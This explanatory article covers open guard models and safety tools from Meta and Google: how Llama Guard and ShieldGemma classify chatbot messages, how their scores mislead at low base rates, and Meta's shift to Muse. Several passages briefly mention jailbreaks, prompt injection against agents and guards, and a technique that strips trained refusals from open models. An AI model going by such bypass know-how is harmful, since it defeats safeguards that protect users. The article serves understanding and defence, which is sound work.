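# Open guard models and safety tools released by AI developers

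## What guard models and safety tools do, and how they are scored

Meta, Google, IBM, OpenAI and Anthropic, which build large language models (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT), have all released free software for making such systems safer. Some of it screens the messages sent to and from a chatbot, some tests models for faults, and some lets researchers examine what a model computes internally.

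A developer that releases a guard model or safety tool may have contributed progress on the hard problem of building AI systems that behave as intended, useful engineering that does not advance that problem, or little beyond good publicity. The contribution may differ from tool to tool, depending on what each one does in a working product and how well it does it.

### One message through a guarded system

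Suppose a small company, the *deployer*, runs a homework-help chatbot on a model that another firm built. Before a pupil's message reaches that model, it goes to a *guard model*, a second and often smaller model that labels the text as allowed or not allowed. Many guards also name the rule that the text breaks. The rules come from a *policy*, a written list of harm categories such as violence, fraud or self-harm.

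If the label is "not allowed", the system can block the message immediately, which saves the cost of running the main model. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* lists what an input check should catch, including jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safety training) and attempts to extract personal data. The comparison was made in partnership with the chip maker NVIDIA, which sells its own guard models.

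If the message passes, the main model writes an answer and a guard checks that too, because an innocent-looking request can still produce a harmful answer. The deployer may have to hold the answer back until this second check finishes, which adds delay. Not every product checks both the message and the answer, and a single guard can label both in one call.

Other software or a person then has to act on the label, because the guard itself doesn't block anything. The deployer might refuse the request, log it, or pass it to a human moderator. *Bielik Guard* (Wróbel, Kowalski and colleagues, 2026) describes a Polish guard whose self-harm label is meant to bring up a crisis helpline rather than a bare refusal. The action can also apply to the account. OpenAI may block an individual user whose requests to its hosted models show suspicious biological or chemical activity, and an organisation with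 repeated violations can lose access altogether.

Large companies run several checks in sequence. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), the company handles biology and self-harm with a small, fast classifier that flags any text on these topics, followed by a slower model that reasons through a detailed policy to decide whether the text is allowed. In some launches, this safety reasoning took as much as 16% of total computing power.

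Using a guard is separate from training the main model to refuse. Training a model to decline requests for bomb-making instructions changes its parameters, so copies of the model keep the tendency to refuse unless someone trains it away. A guard leaves the main model unchanged. The deployer can therefore replace the guard easily and, with some guards, rewrite the policy without retraining. However, anyone who runs the same main model without the guard gets unfiltered answers.

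Developers generally train models to refuse harmful requests and also put guards around them. For its GPT-6 Astra model, OpenAI described layers of trained refusals, classifiers around the model, and later detection and disruption of abusers. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), in its second key update, describes developers adopting this approach, usually called defence in depth, to limit the damage when any one safeguard fails. The layers are not independent, though. Unit 42, the research team of the security vendor Palo Alto Networks, found that output guards raised few false alarms, and attributed this largely to the main models, which refused harmful requests and answered benign ones harmlessly. Where the models' safety training fell short, the output guards did not reliably catch the harmful responses.

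### Three kinds of release

Guard models are intended for deployers. Some makers publish them as *open weights*, parameters that anyone may download and run under a licence. Meta's Llama Guard is the best-known example. Other makers run the guard on their own servers and offer it as a *hosted moderation API*, which customers query over the internet.

Test suites and evaluation frameworks run before a product launches, or whenever its model changes. They send a model a large set of prompts or staged situations and score what it does, but they don't fix the faults they find. Model developers, security teams and outside evaluators use them for red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave. AI Alliance's *Trust and Safety at Meta* contrasts them with guards, using Meta's releases from the time of Llama 3. The CyberSecEval 2 suite measured, among other things, how readily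 a model helped with cyberattacks and how often it refused harmless requests that looked suspicious, whereas Llama Guard 2 filtered text in the running product.

Researchers use interpretability tools to break a model's internal activity into parts they can examine, so they can investigate which internal signals led to a given answer. These tools require access to the model's parameters, and the homework company would rarely have a use for them.

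*Alignment research* is work on making a model pursue the goals that people intend for it, and on checking that it does. *Catastrophic risk* is the risk of mass casualties or of people losing control of AI systems. Guard policies mostly deal with smaller-scale harm. Bielik Guard's five categories, for example, are hate, vulgarity, sexual content, crime and self-harm, though some other policies also cover weapons and malware. A guard's score does not measure whether the main model is aligned. The guard could catch every slur and scam while the main model pursued a goal that nobody gave it. Interpretability tools and tests for deceptive behaviour do aim at alignment, but whether each one succeeds has to be judged separately.

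### Recall, precision and the rest

A guard can miss something harmful or flag something harmless. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) gives the example of a question about how to "kill" a computer process, which a guard may wrongly flag if it relies too heavily on alarming words. Test sets such as XSTest, which contains 250 safe prompts with words of that kind and 200 unsafe prompts, check for both errors.

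Three rates describe the errors:

- *Recall* is the share of harmful items that the guard flags.
- *False positive rate* is the share of harmless items that it wrongly flags. (Some tests report specificity instead, which is 100% minus this.)
- *Precision* is the share of flagged items that really are harmful.

Recall is calculated only from harmful items and the false positive rate only from harmless ones, so neither depends directly on how common harmful items are. Precision is calculated from both groups, so it depends heavily on how common harmful items are.

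F1 combines precision and recall in a single score from 0 to 1, their harmonic mean:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it stays close to the lower of the two. A guard with perfect precision and 10% recall gets an F1 of 0.18, where an ordinary average would give it 0.55. F1 does not show whether a guard's errors are mostly false alarms or mostly misses. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 guards on prompts of which 57% were unsafe. Llama Guard 2 and the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 had similar F1 scores, 0.70 and 0.73, but Llama Guard 2 had a much higher rate of false alarms than of misses, and Llama Guard 3 had the reverse.

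A guard usually chooses its label by estimating how likely the text is to be harmful and flagging it if the estimate is above a threshold. Lowering the threshold raises recall, but it also raises the false positive rate. Plotting recall against the false positive rate for every possible threshold gives a curve, which the *area under the curve* (AUC) summarizes in one number. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful message gets a higher estimate than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin and 1 is perfect.

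AUC is useful for comparing guards before anyone has picked a threshold, but a deployer has to pick one. *SITO* (Tuzhykov, 2026), a commissioned study of a commercial text-safety service, found an AUC of 1.000 for messages about gambling harm, meaning the risk scores separated harmful messages from harmless ones perfectly. The service's recommended actions still left 14.4% of the harmful messages unflagged.

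Accuracy, the share of all labels that are right, can hide poor recall at low false positive rates. In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) trained a safety classifier to write out its reasoning before deciding. Averaged over nine test sets, it reached 80.6% accuracy and 76.9% recall, with a false positive rate of 15.3%. When they tightened the threshold to hold false positives at 1%, recall fell to 13.8%, compared with 40.0% without the written reasoning. They suggest that reasoning pushed the model's estimates towards 0 or 1, making wrong answers look as certain as right ones, so no threshold could separate them. These figures come from a single fine-tuned model, and other guards may not lose as much recall, but they show why a guard's overall score is poor evidence of how it will perform at the low false positive rates a busy product needs.

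### A million messages a day

Suppose a guard with seemingly good scores, 90% recall and a 2% false positive rate, screens one million messages a day for a service, and 0.1% of those messages are harmful.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Harmful | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Harmless | 19,980 | 979,020 | 999,000 |
| All messages | 20,880 | 979,120 | 1,000,000 |

Precision is 900 divided by 20,880, or about 4.3%. For every harmful message that the guard flags, it flags some 22 harmless ones. The general formula, which *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) sets out for rare events of any kind, is

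$$\text{precision} = \frac{p \times \text{recall}}{p \times \text{recall} + (1-p) \times \text{false positive rate}}$$

where $p$ is the share of messages that are harmful. Hold the guard fixed, let $p$ shrink, and precision goes towards zero.

On a test set that is half harmful and half harmless, the same guard would have a precision of 97.8% and an F1 of 0.94, but on the million messages its F1 is 0.08. Accuracy is also a poor measure here, because the guard labels 98.0% of the messages correctly, while a program that never flagged anything would label 99.9% correctly.

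The assumed rate of 0.1% may be too high for a single serious harm and much too low for a broad policy on an open chatbot. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent and 0.01% contain possible signs of psychosis or mania, though OpenAI warns that both figures could change materially. In ToxicChat, a set of real prompts from a public chatbot demo, about 7% are toxic. At that rate the same guard would have a precision of 77%, which many deployers could accept. A deployer therefore first needs to know what share of its own users' messages is harmful, which no benchmark can measure.

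There is some direct evidence that most of a guard's flags can be wrong on ordinary traffic. Wróbel and colleagues ran several guards on 3,000 randomly chosen prompts from Polish users. Llama Guard 3 8B flagged 10.8% of them, and human annotators applying Llama Guard's own policy judged only 13.6% of those flags correct. The figure for Bielik Guard was 77.7%. The comparison comes from Bielik Guard's makers and covers only one language. It also doesn't measure recall, because the annotators looked only at text that at least one guard had flagged. *Baszta* (2026), which presents another Polish guard, reports a different ranking on test sets that were 43.7% and 100% harmful. It attributes the difference to the share of harmful text, since a guard that flags broadly does well where harm is common and badly on ordinary traffic, so both results are correct for the text they were measured on.

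The deployer can have people review the 20,880 flagged messages or have software block them automatically. At 30 seconds per message, review takes 174 hours a day, or about 22 full-time reviewers, to find 900 harmful messages. Automatic blocking needs no reviewers, but it refuses one in fifty harmless messages. *Challenges and Remedies of Domain-Specific Classifiers as LLM Guardrails* describes guards of this kind, using a self-harm detector as the example, that did reasonably well on benchmarks but became almost unusable in deployment because of false refusals.

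A small deployer, with ten thousand messages a day, has a milder version of the problem. It would get roughly 209 flags a day, nine of them real, and one person could read them all in under two hours. But the proportion of false alarms is just as high, and a reviewer who has dismissed twenty in a row may well dismiss the real one too.

Raising the threshold lowers the false positive rate, but in practice it also lowers recall. In this example, the false positive rate would have to fall from 2% to about 0.09% for half the flags to be right at 90% recall. When Bielik Guard's developers recalibrated the crime category of their smaller model, its false positive rate on real prompts fell from 1.20% to 0.63%, but its recall on a test set made up almost entirely of crime-related prompts fell from 70.2% to 55.7%.

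Rates that low are also hard to verify. In three of the six categories that Tuzhykov tested, the service flagged none of the harmless English messages. But each category had only a little over a hundred such messages, so the true false positive rate could have been as high as 3.2%. At that rate, with 1% of traffic harmful, precision could have been as low as about 20%. To be reasonably confident that the rate is under 0.09%, a deployer would need to test more than 3,000 harmless messages, preferably from its own users, and get no false flags.

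The other remedy is to run a second, slower check on whatever the first guard flags, as OpenAI does internally. If this check confirms 90% of the real cases and clears 95% of the false ones, the day's flags drop to 1,809, of which 810 are harmful. Precision rises to 45%, while overall recall falls to 81%. These figures assume that the second model does not make the same mistakes as the first. With open weights, a small deployer avoids the cost of training either model, but it still has to run both, label a sample of its own traffic to set the thresholds, and pay someone to review the remaining flags.

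## Meta's Llama Guard, from 2023 to the Muse models

Until late 2023, deployers who wanted to screen a chatbot's messages generally had to send them to another company's moderation service. On 7 December 2023, Meta released Llama Guard, a guard model that deployers could download and run themselves. It was one of the first two releases in Meta's larger Purple Llama project.

### What Purple Llama promised

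Meta's *Announcing Purple Llama* (2023) describes an umbrella project of free tools and tests for people who build on open models. Llama Guard came out alongside CyberSecEval, a set of cybersecurity tests, and Meta promised more tools. The "purple" in the name comes from computer security, where a red team attacks a system, a blue team defends it and a purple team does both.

Meta said it released the tools to "level the playing field". It argued that developers could not deal with the problems of AI in isolation, and that shared tools would help them follow the practices in its guide for Llama 2, its 2023 open-weight language model. One of those practices was to check all of the model's inputs and outputs.

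Meta also had a commercial reason. Developers had downloaded Llama models more than 100 million times, and Meta wrote in the announcement about building trust in those developers. A company that serves a model from its own computers can put a filter in front of it. Meta could not do that for downloaded copies of Llama, so any filter it offered had to be downloadable too.

Meta named 20 partners, including the cloud providers AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle, the chip makers AMD, Intel and Nvidia, and the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The others were the AI Alliance, Anyscale, Bain, Cloudflare, Databricks, Dell Technologies, Dropbox, IBM, MLCommons, Orange, Scale AI and Together.AI. Meta did not explain what most of the partners would do. MLCommons, a consortium that publishes shared AI benchmarks, mattered most for Llama Guard because later versions use its list of hazards.

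In *Announcing Purple Llama*, a blog note on the release, the programmer Simon Willison complained that Meta mentioned prompt injection only once in its materials and described it wrongly. Prompt injection means hiding instructions in text that a model will read, such as a web page or an email, so that the model follows the attacker instead of its user. Meta later released Prompt Guard, a separate classifier for prompt injection.

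### Turning a language model into a classifier

In *Llama Guard*, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) explain why they did not reuse existing moderation services. Those services applied a fixed policy, did not distinguish a user's request from a chatbot's answer, and ran on fairly small models that customers could not retrain.

Llama Guard starts from the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, the smallest of three sizes, which the team chose to keep running costs down. A language model of this kind continues whatever text it receives. The team's method was to write the classification job out as text and train the model to continue it with a verdict. The text has four parts, shown here with the paper's own example, slightly paraphrased:

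| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Task | Check whether the assistant's messages contain unsafe content under the policy below |
| Policy | A numbered list of categories, each with what the assistant should not do and what it can do. Number 3 is criminal planning |
| Conversation | A user asks how to buy a tiger in America. The assistant suggests stealing one from a zoo |
| Answer format | "safe" or "unsafe" on the first line. If unsafe, the codes of the broken categories on the second |
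| *Llama Guard's answer* | "unsafe", then "O3" |

If the task is to check the user's message instead, the answer is "safe", since there is nothing wrong with asking how to buy a tiger. The same model does both jobs, with only the wording of the task changed. Inan and colleagues believed they were the first to treat the two as separate moderation tasks.

"Safe" and "unsafe" are each a single token, the unit of text that the model produces in one step, so deployers can also use the probability the model gives to "unsafe" as its first token as a harm score and apply a threshold to it. To score a single category, they include only that category in the policy.

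The training data came from conversations Anthropic had published for harmlessness research. Inan and colleagues kept the first human message of each conversation and had one of Meta's Llama models write new replies, some of which complied and some refused. Meta's in-house red team then labelled each message and reply as safe or unsafe and named the category. This produced 13,997 labelled pairs, three quarters of them for training and the rest for testing. Training took 500 steps on a single machine with eight graphics processors, which is very little for a language model.

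The categories vary widely in size. Criminal planning accounts for 3,915 of the messages, guns and illegal weapons for 166, and self-harm for 89. Since a quarter of the messages are used for testing, the paper's separate score for self-harm is based on about 22 harmful messages.

If every training example had listed the same six categories in the same order, the model could have memorised the policy and ignored the prompt. To prevent this, the team randomly removed categories that an example did not violate. In other examples, they removed every category the text violated and changed the label to "safe". They also shuffled the category numbers. As a result, the same text could be unsafe under one policy and safe under another, so the model had to use the policy in the prompt to get the label right.

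This lets a deployer change the policy without retraining. The simplest way is to replace the category names and descriptions in the prompt, which researchers call zero-shot prompting. In few-shot prompting, the deployer also adds two to four examples for each category, including safe ones that look unsafe. The homework company from the previous section could delete the category for sexual content when it screens a biology course, or add one for requests to write a whole essay. The paper has only limited evidence on how well the guard would apply a category that it never saw in training.

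### What the paper found

The main measure is the area under the precision-recall curve. Like the AUC in the previous section, it has a perfect score of 1, but its curve plots precision against recall.

| Test set | Llama Guard | OpenAI moderation API | Perspective API |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Meta's own, user messages | 0.945 | 0.764 | 0.728 |
| Meta's own, replies | 0.953 | 0.769 | 0.699 |
| OpenAI's moderation set | 0.847 | 0.856 | 0.787 |
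| ToxicChat | 0.626 | 0.588 | 0.532 |

(Perspective is a Google service for spotting abusive comments.)

The large lead on Meta's own test set is weak evidence that Llama Guard was the better guard. Llama Guard's training and test data came from the same pool, and the same team labeled both under the same policy. The rivals were built for other policies. OpenAI's service, for instance, had no category for guns and illegal weapons, and scored 0.035 there. The two public test sets allow a fairer comparison. Llama Guard was slightly behind OpenAI's service on OpenAI's data and slightly ahead on ToxicChat. Roughly matching the established hosted service was still a good result for a small model that anyone could download.

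In 2023, a general model could already do much of a guard model's work. Given the policy in a prompt and no special training, GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, caught 94.7% of the harmful messages in Meta's test set, against 86.4% for Llama Guard. But GPT-4 raised more false alarms, with a precision of 71.7% against 88.0%, and Llama Guard was cheap enough to run on every message.

The evidence on changing the policy is mixed. Putting OpenAI's categories in the prompt raised Llama Guard's score on OpenAI's moderation set only slightly, from 0.837 with its original policy to 0.847. Adding examples raised it further, to 0.872. One reason the new categories made little difference may be that the two policies overlap heavily. Llama Guard did worse at naming the right category, partly because its own policy did not separate hate from violence as OpenAI's did.

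Retraining on the new task gave a clearer gain. Llama Guard needed only 20% of ToxicChat's training data to match an ordinary Llama 2 trained on all of it. For a company with a few thousand labelled messages of its own, needing less data probably matters more than the zero-shot results.

The paper does not report a false positive rate. Slightly over half the replies in its data are unsafe, and at the standard threshold Llama Guard had 90.0% precision and 86.7% recall on replies. These figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 11% of harmless replies, compared with 2% in the previous section's example.

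Inan and colleagues also list among the guard's limits that all its training examples were in English and that its knowledge is limited to its training data. Because the guard is itself a language model, they add, an attacker may be able to change its verdict with prompt injection.

### Versions 2, 3 and 4

Meta built each later version from a newer Llama model.

| Version | Base model and size | Languages | Images | Harm categories | Licence |
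|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard (2023) | Llama 2, 7B | English | No | 6, Meta's own | Llama 2 Community |
| Llama Guard 2 (2024) | Llama 3, 8B | English | No | MLCommons policy as first announced | Llama 3 Community |
| Llama Guard 3 (2024) | Llama 3.1 (8B) and Llama 3.2 (1B and 11B) | 8 in the 8B model | One at a time, 11B model only | 14 in the 8B model, 13 in the 1B | Llama 3.2 Community |
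| Llama Guard 4 (2025) | Llama 4 Scout, cut down to 12B | The same 8 | Several at once | 14 | Llama 4 Community |

(B stands for billions of parameters.)

Meta made its biggest change to the policy in version 2, replacing its own six categories with the list from MLCommons. The list now has 13 hazards: violent crimes, non-violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, defamation, specialised advice, privacy, intellectual property, indiscriminate weapons, hate, suicide and self-harm, sexual content, and elections. Meta added a fourteenth, abuse of code interpreters, for models that can run programs. Guards from different makers are easier to compare if they use the same list.

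Some of these hazards are hard to judge from the text alone. A statement is defamatory only if it is false, for example, and a classifier without access to current facts often can't check that. Meta's *Llama-Guard-4-12B*, the documentation for the latest version, lists defamation, intellectual property and elections as such categories, and recommends more complex systems for deployers to whom they matter. The "specialised advice" category covers medical, legal and financial advice, which some products exist to give, so their makers would have to remove or rewrite it.

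Meta built Llama Guard 4 from Llama 4 Scout, a *mixture-of-experts* model. Each mixture-of-experts layer in Scout has 16 specialised blocks, a router that picks among them for each piece of text, and one shared block that processes everything. Meta deleted the specialised blocks and the routers, which left a 12-billion-parameter model small enough for one graphics processor. Meta then trained it on the data from Llama Guard 3, plus more examples in other languages and some with several images.

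In Meta's own tests of replies in English, version 4 has a recall of 69%, four points higher than the 8-billion-parameter version 3, and a false positive rate of 11%, three points lower. Recall averages 43% across the seven other languages, slightly lower than version 3's. It is 41% with a single image and 61% with several.

The test sets and policies differ from those of 2023, so these worse figures don't show that the guard got worse. They do give a deployer a realistic idea of what to expect. If 1% of a chatbot's English replies were harmful, a guard with these scores would miss nearly a third of the harmful ones, and only about 6% of its flags would be correct. The false positive rate would be lower on ordinary traffic if the test set's harmless replies were unusually tricky. Llama Guard 3's many false alarms in the Polish trial give little reason to expect this, although Polish is not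 one of its eight languages.

Meta published no comparison with other companies' guards this time, saying that they follow different policies. That objection is fair and applies equally to the 2023 paper. In a 2026 outside test, Wu and colleagues found that version 4 scored below the 8-billion-parameter version 3 on prompts, with an F1 of 0.67 against 0.73. Several newer guards from other makers scored above 0.85.

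Meta had promised to license Purple Llama's components permissively. According to project records copied by Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, the tests carry the MIT licence, which allows almost any use. The guards carry the same licences as the Llama models. Under the Llama 4 licence, a company that had more than 700 million monthly users when Llama 4 came out needs Meta's permission. Anyone who distributes the guard must display "Built with Llama", and anyone who uses its outputs to train and distribute another model must start that model's name with "Llama". Most deployers could accept these terms, but they would be more awkward for a small developer who wanted to train a competing guard on Llama Guard's labels.

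The licence also makes deployers "solely responsible" for deciding whether the model suits their purpose. The release therefore only partly removes small companies' disadvantage, because they still have to pay to run and check the guard. Hugging Face counted about 155,000 downloads of version 4 in one month in mid-2026, though one organisation can account for many of those.

### The change to Muse

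On 8 April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark, the first model from its new Superintelligence Labs, without publishing its weights. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) called it a clean break from Llama, though Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, promised that the family would include open models. *Life After Llama* reported that the decision worried developers who had built projects on Llama.

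Meta returned to open weights in August, but only for a smaller model, Muse Glimmer. It has 30 billion parameters and is meant for personal assistants that run on a user's computer. Its Apache 2.0 licence is much looser than any Llama licence. The Indian Express' *Meta launches Muse Glimmer* (2026) reports that Meta checked the model against the company's safety framework before releasing it.

In October Meta launched a stronger closed model, Muse Wonder, and on 15 October it released the weights of Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion parameters. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, said the company generally keeps its most advanced technology closed for security and performance reasons, according to TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*.

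Meta still runs guards around its own products. *How We Built Safety Into Muse* (Sheasha, 2026) describes the protections in the Muse agent, a personal assistant that Meta launched on 8 September. Muse can read a user's email and calendar, run programs and work unattended. Each user's agent runs on its own virtual computer in the cloud, inside a sealed-off area. A service named "hatch-safety" runs outside that area, where the agent can't interfere with it, and uses separate models and classifiers to inspect requests to the main model and its responses.

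This is the arrangement Meta recommended to Llama developers in 2023. Llama Guard mostly checks conversations for harmful content, while the Muse classifiers also check for prompt injection, since an agent that reads email will eventually read one written by an attacker. As further protection, the agent never sees the user's real passwords or keys, and a component called the Sentinel controls every contact with the outside world. Meta offers up to $130,000 to anyone who reports a successful prompt injection affecting one user, which suggests that it expects some attacks to succeed.

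Meta also considers safeguards of this kind when deciding what it can release. Before launching the closed Muse Spark Contemplating, Meta could not rule out "high risk" in chemistry and biology without safeguards. With them, it rated the remaining risk "moderate or lower", according to its *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report*. Pogorelec (2026), in *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf*, reports the same two findings for Muse Wonder. These are Meta's own ratings, and the safeguards include both the models' trained refusals and the filters around them.

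Meta took a different approach with Muse Spark Open. The model received extra safety training to make it harder to misuse when run without guardrails, according to The Free Press Journal's *Meta Releases Muse Spark Open*. This suits open weights because anyone who downloads the model gets its trained refusals but can leave out a separate guard. However, removing the refusals may take only modest effort. For their 2026 test, Wu and colleagues used versions of two open models, Qwen3-8B and Gemma 4, edited with a known technique that suppresses refusals and leaves most other abilities intact.

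### Whether Llama Guard has a successor

There is no sign that Meta has released a guard model since Llama Guard 4 in April 2025, about a year and a half before Muse Spark Open. In August 2026, the model list on Meta's developer site included several Muse models, Llama 4 and Llama 3, but no separate guard model. A later version of the list, on the page for *Muse Spark 1.3*, had none either. This is weak evidence, because neither list has a separate entry for Llama Guard 4.

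Meta put Llama Guard 4 in the same Hugging Face collection as the Llama 4 models, where anyone downloading Llama 4 would come across it. The collection for Meta's *Muse Glimmer* has the model, compressed versions for smaller machines and an add-on that speeds up its output, but no guard model.

There is also no sign of a recommendation to use a guard. Hugging Face's launch guide, *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026), gives code for running the model on text, images and video, connecting it to tools and hosting it online, but none of that code includes a guard. Meta's *Llama Protections* page, still online in May 2026, generally advises filtering all inputs and outputs and combining Meta's tools with other guardrails, but it addresses users of Llama.

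The Purple Llama repository, where Meta keeps the project's code, was open and active in early 2025. The latest evidence of upkeep is a contributor's summary for February 2026, published by Exceeds AI, which describes updates to outside software components and a general clean-up. Someone was still maintaining the code two months before Muse Spark appeared, but this was routine upkeep rather than work on a new guard. There is no evidence either way for the months since.

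The most likely reason Meta has not released a guard model for Muse is that Llama Guard was part of the Llama product line. Meta built each version from a current Llama model to cover what that generation could do, such as new languages or images. When Meta moved to Muse, it kept developing classifiers for its own service but had less reason to release one for others. Meta has not given this explanation, and it could still release a guard for the open Muse models.

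In the meantime, a deployer can put Llama Guard 4 in front of Muse Glimmer, since the guard needs only the text and images of a conversation, regardless of which model produced them, but the fit is poor. Meta trained Glimmer on data in more than 100 languages, while the guard supports eight. Glimmer accepts video, which its software samples at up to 96 frames per clip, but Meta tested the guard mostly on prompts with about three images. Glimmer is also designed to act as an agent, and prompt-injection attacks on it succeeded 28.4% of the time in the test that Hugging Face lists. For those attacks, Meta refers Llama Guard 4 users to Prompt Guard 2, which it also released in 2025.

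## Google's ShieldGemma

Google builds its Gemma family of open-weight language models with the technology behind its closed Gemini models. On 31 July 2024, nearly eight months after Llama Guard, it added a guard model, ShieldGemma. The launch, covered in The Next Web's *Google DeepMind launches 2B parameter Gemma 2 model* (2024), also included a small version of Gemma 2 and the interpretability tool Gemma Scope. Google's reason for releasing ShieldGemma was close to Meta's for Llama Guard. According to Google's *Smaller, Safer, More Transparent*, deploying open models responsibly takes significant effort, and ready-made classifiers would help developers do it.

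ShieldGemma comes in three sizes, with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, all built on Gemma 2 and all for English text only. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *ShieldGemma*, explain that small guards suit live filtering, where delay and cost matter, while larger ones suit slower jobs such as grading another model's answers. The guard targets four kinds of harm:

- *Sexually explicit information*, except medical terms and sex education.
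- *Hate speech*, meaning attacks on people for attributes such as race, religion or disability.
- *Harassment*, meaning threats, bullying or abuse aimed at another individual.
- *Dangerous content*, such as help with building explosives, promotion of terrorism or instructions for suicide.

### From "Yes" and "No" to a score

ShieldGemma's prompt contains the message to check, one rule, and the question of whether the message breaks the rule. The answer must start with "Yes" or "No". When the guard checks a chatbot's reply, the prompt also includes the user's message as context.

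The deployer's software doesn't need the written answer. It reads how likely the model was to begin with each of the two words and turns those likelihoods into a score:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\exp(LL(\text{Yes})/T) + \alpha}{\exp(LL(\text{Yes})/T) + \exp(LL(\text{No})/T) + 2\alpha}$$

$LL$ is the log likelihood, the natural logarithm of the probability the model gives a word, and exp turns it back into a probability. $T$ and $\alpha$ are settings that make the scores more cautious. Zeng, Liu and colleagues used $T = 1$ and $\alpha = 0$ in their tests, which reduces the formula to the probability of "Yes" divided by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No".

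Suppose the homework company checks three messages against the rule on dangerous content. The probabilities are invented, and the remaining 10% in each row goes to other words.

| Message | "Yes" | "No" | Score | Blocked at 0.3 | Blocked at 0.5 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|---|
| Why does gunpowder burn so fast? | 0.09 | 0.81 | 0.10 | No | No |
| What was in medieval gunpowder? | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.40 | Yes | No |
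| How can I make gunpowder in my bedroom? | 0.72 | 0.18 | 0.80 | Yes | Yes |

For the second message, $LL(\text{Yes})$ is −1.02 and $LL(\text{No})$ is −0.62, so the score is 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.54) = 0.40. A threshold of 0.5 lets this history question through, while 0.3 blocks it. At 0.9 the guard would block nothing, not even the request for bedroom gunpowder.

Raising $T$ to 2 would pull the three scores towards 0.5, to 0.25, 0.45 and 0.67, but leave them in the same order. The value of $\alpha$ matters most when the model gives little probability to either word, perhaps because the prompt was garbled. With 2% for "Yes" and 1% for "No", the plain formula gives a fairly confident 0.67, but an $\alpha$ of 0.1 lowers it to 0.52.

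Llama Guard also lets deployers use the probability of its first word, but this is the only way Google recommends running ShieldGemma. ShieldGemma has no safety training for conversation, so Zeng, Liu and colleagues warn that it could write harmful text if someone used it as a chatbot. They also found that it may apply policies too strictly, and advise deployers to adjust the thresholds for their own product.

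ShieldGemma scores a message against each rule separately, so a deployer can be strict about sexual content and lenient about harassment. To get a single verdict on a message, the team took the highest score across all the rules.

### Synthetic training data

Real conversations contain few harmful examples and raise privacy problems, so Google's team used a four-step process in which language models wrote most of the training text.

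In the generation step, Gemini listed sensitive topics, subtopics and uses such as emails or reports, and a model then wrote requests that combined them. For example, combining chefs, stereotypes, hate speech, a report and the UK led to a request for a report on how hot-headed and bossy head chefs are. This step produced 50,000 user messages and 50,000 message-reply pairs. The text did not have to break a rule, because human raters would later judge whether it did.

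One model generated critiques of batches of these examples, and another used the critiques to write 20,000 new ones, some to add variety and others to be harder to classify. The team also took 14,000 examples from the Anthropic conversations that Meta had used for Llama Guard, bringing the total to 134,000.

Paying people to label every example would have been expensive, and many examples were near-duplicates or too easy to teach the guard much. The team grouped similar texts together and used an earlier Gemma model to estimate the chance that each one broke a policy. They favoured texts with estimates near 50%, where the model was most uncertain, but kept some high-confidence examples in case the model was wrong about them. They cut the pool to 15,000 by drawing from each group in turn.

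Three people rated each example, and the majority decided the label. The team trained on 10,500 examples and kept 4,500 for testing. To make the guard treat different groups alike, the team then added copies of training examples with one identity term, such as a nationality, swapped for another. People reviewed these copies and removed the bad ones.

Zeng, Liu and colleagues used 10,500 training examples to match the amount used for the first Llama Guard. This was enough to get good scores, but they tested no other amount, so a larger set might have improved them. One likely reason so few examples were enough is that modern language models can already roughly recognize hate speech or a bomb recipe. On Google's own test prompts, GPT-4 reached an F1 of 0.81 with no training for the task, compared with 0.83 for the 9-billion-parameter ShieldGemma. The selection step probably helped too, but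 the team did not compare it with picking examples at random.

### The claimed gains

Google's main claims are that ShieldGemma outscores Llama Guard by 10.8 points and WildGuard, another open guard from 2024, by 4.3. Google made both comparisons itself, running ShieldGemma on two public test sets and taking the other models' scores from earlier papers, including Meta's on Llama Guard. The two claims use different measures. The first is the difference in area under the precision-recall curve, averaged over the two sets. The second is a difference in F1 on the same sets, because WildGuard gives only a label, with no score to plot.

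| Test set and measure | ShieldGemma 9B | Llama Guard 7B | WildGuard 7B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| OpenAI's moderation set, area | 0.907 | 0.847 | – |
| ToxicChat, area | 0.782 | 0.626 | – |
| OpenAI's moderation set, F1 | 0.821 | 0.758 | 0.721 |
| ToxicChat, F1 | 0.694 | 0.616 | 0.708 |

ShieldGemma does considerably better than Llama Guard on both sets, but this doesn't show that synthetic data caused the gain. Google built ShieldGemma on Gemma 2, which is newer than the Llama 2 model behind Llama Guard, and the better base model may explain much of the difference.

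The gain over WildGuard is less certain. WildGuard did slightly better on ToxicChat, which consists of real chatbot prompts, and ShieldGemma's average lead comes entirely from OpenAI's dataset. ShieldGemma's F1 is also the best it achieved at any threshold, while WildGuard's was calculated from the labels it produced. A deployer has to choose a threshold before seeing the traffic, so ShieldGemma's F1 would usually be lower in practice.

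Model size made little difference. Averaged over the two public datasets, the area under the curve was less than two points higher for the 27-billion-parameter version than for the 2-billion version, which is much cheaper to run. This may be the paper's most useful result for small deployers.

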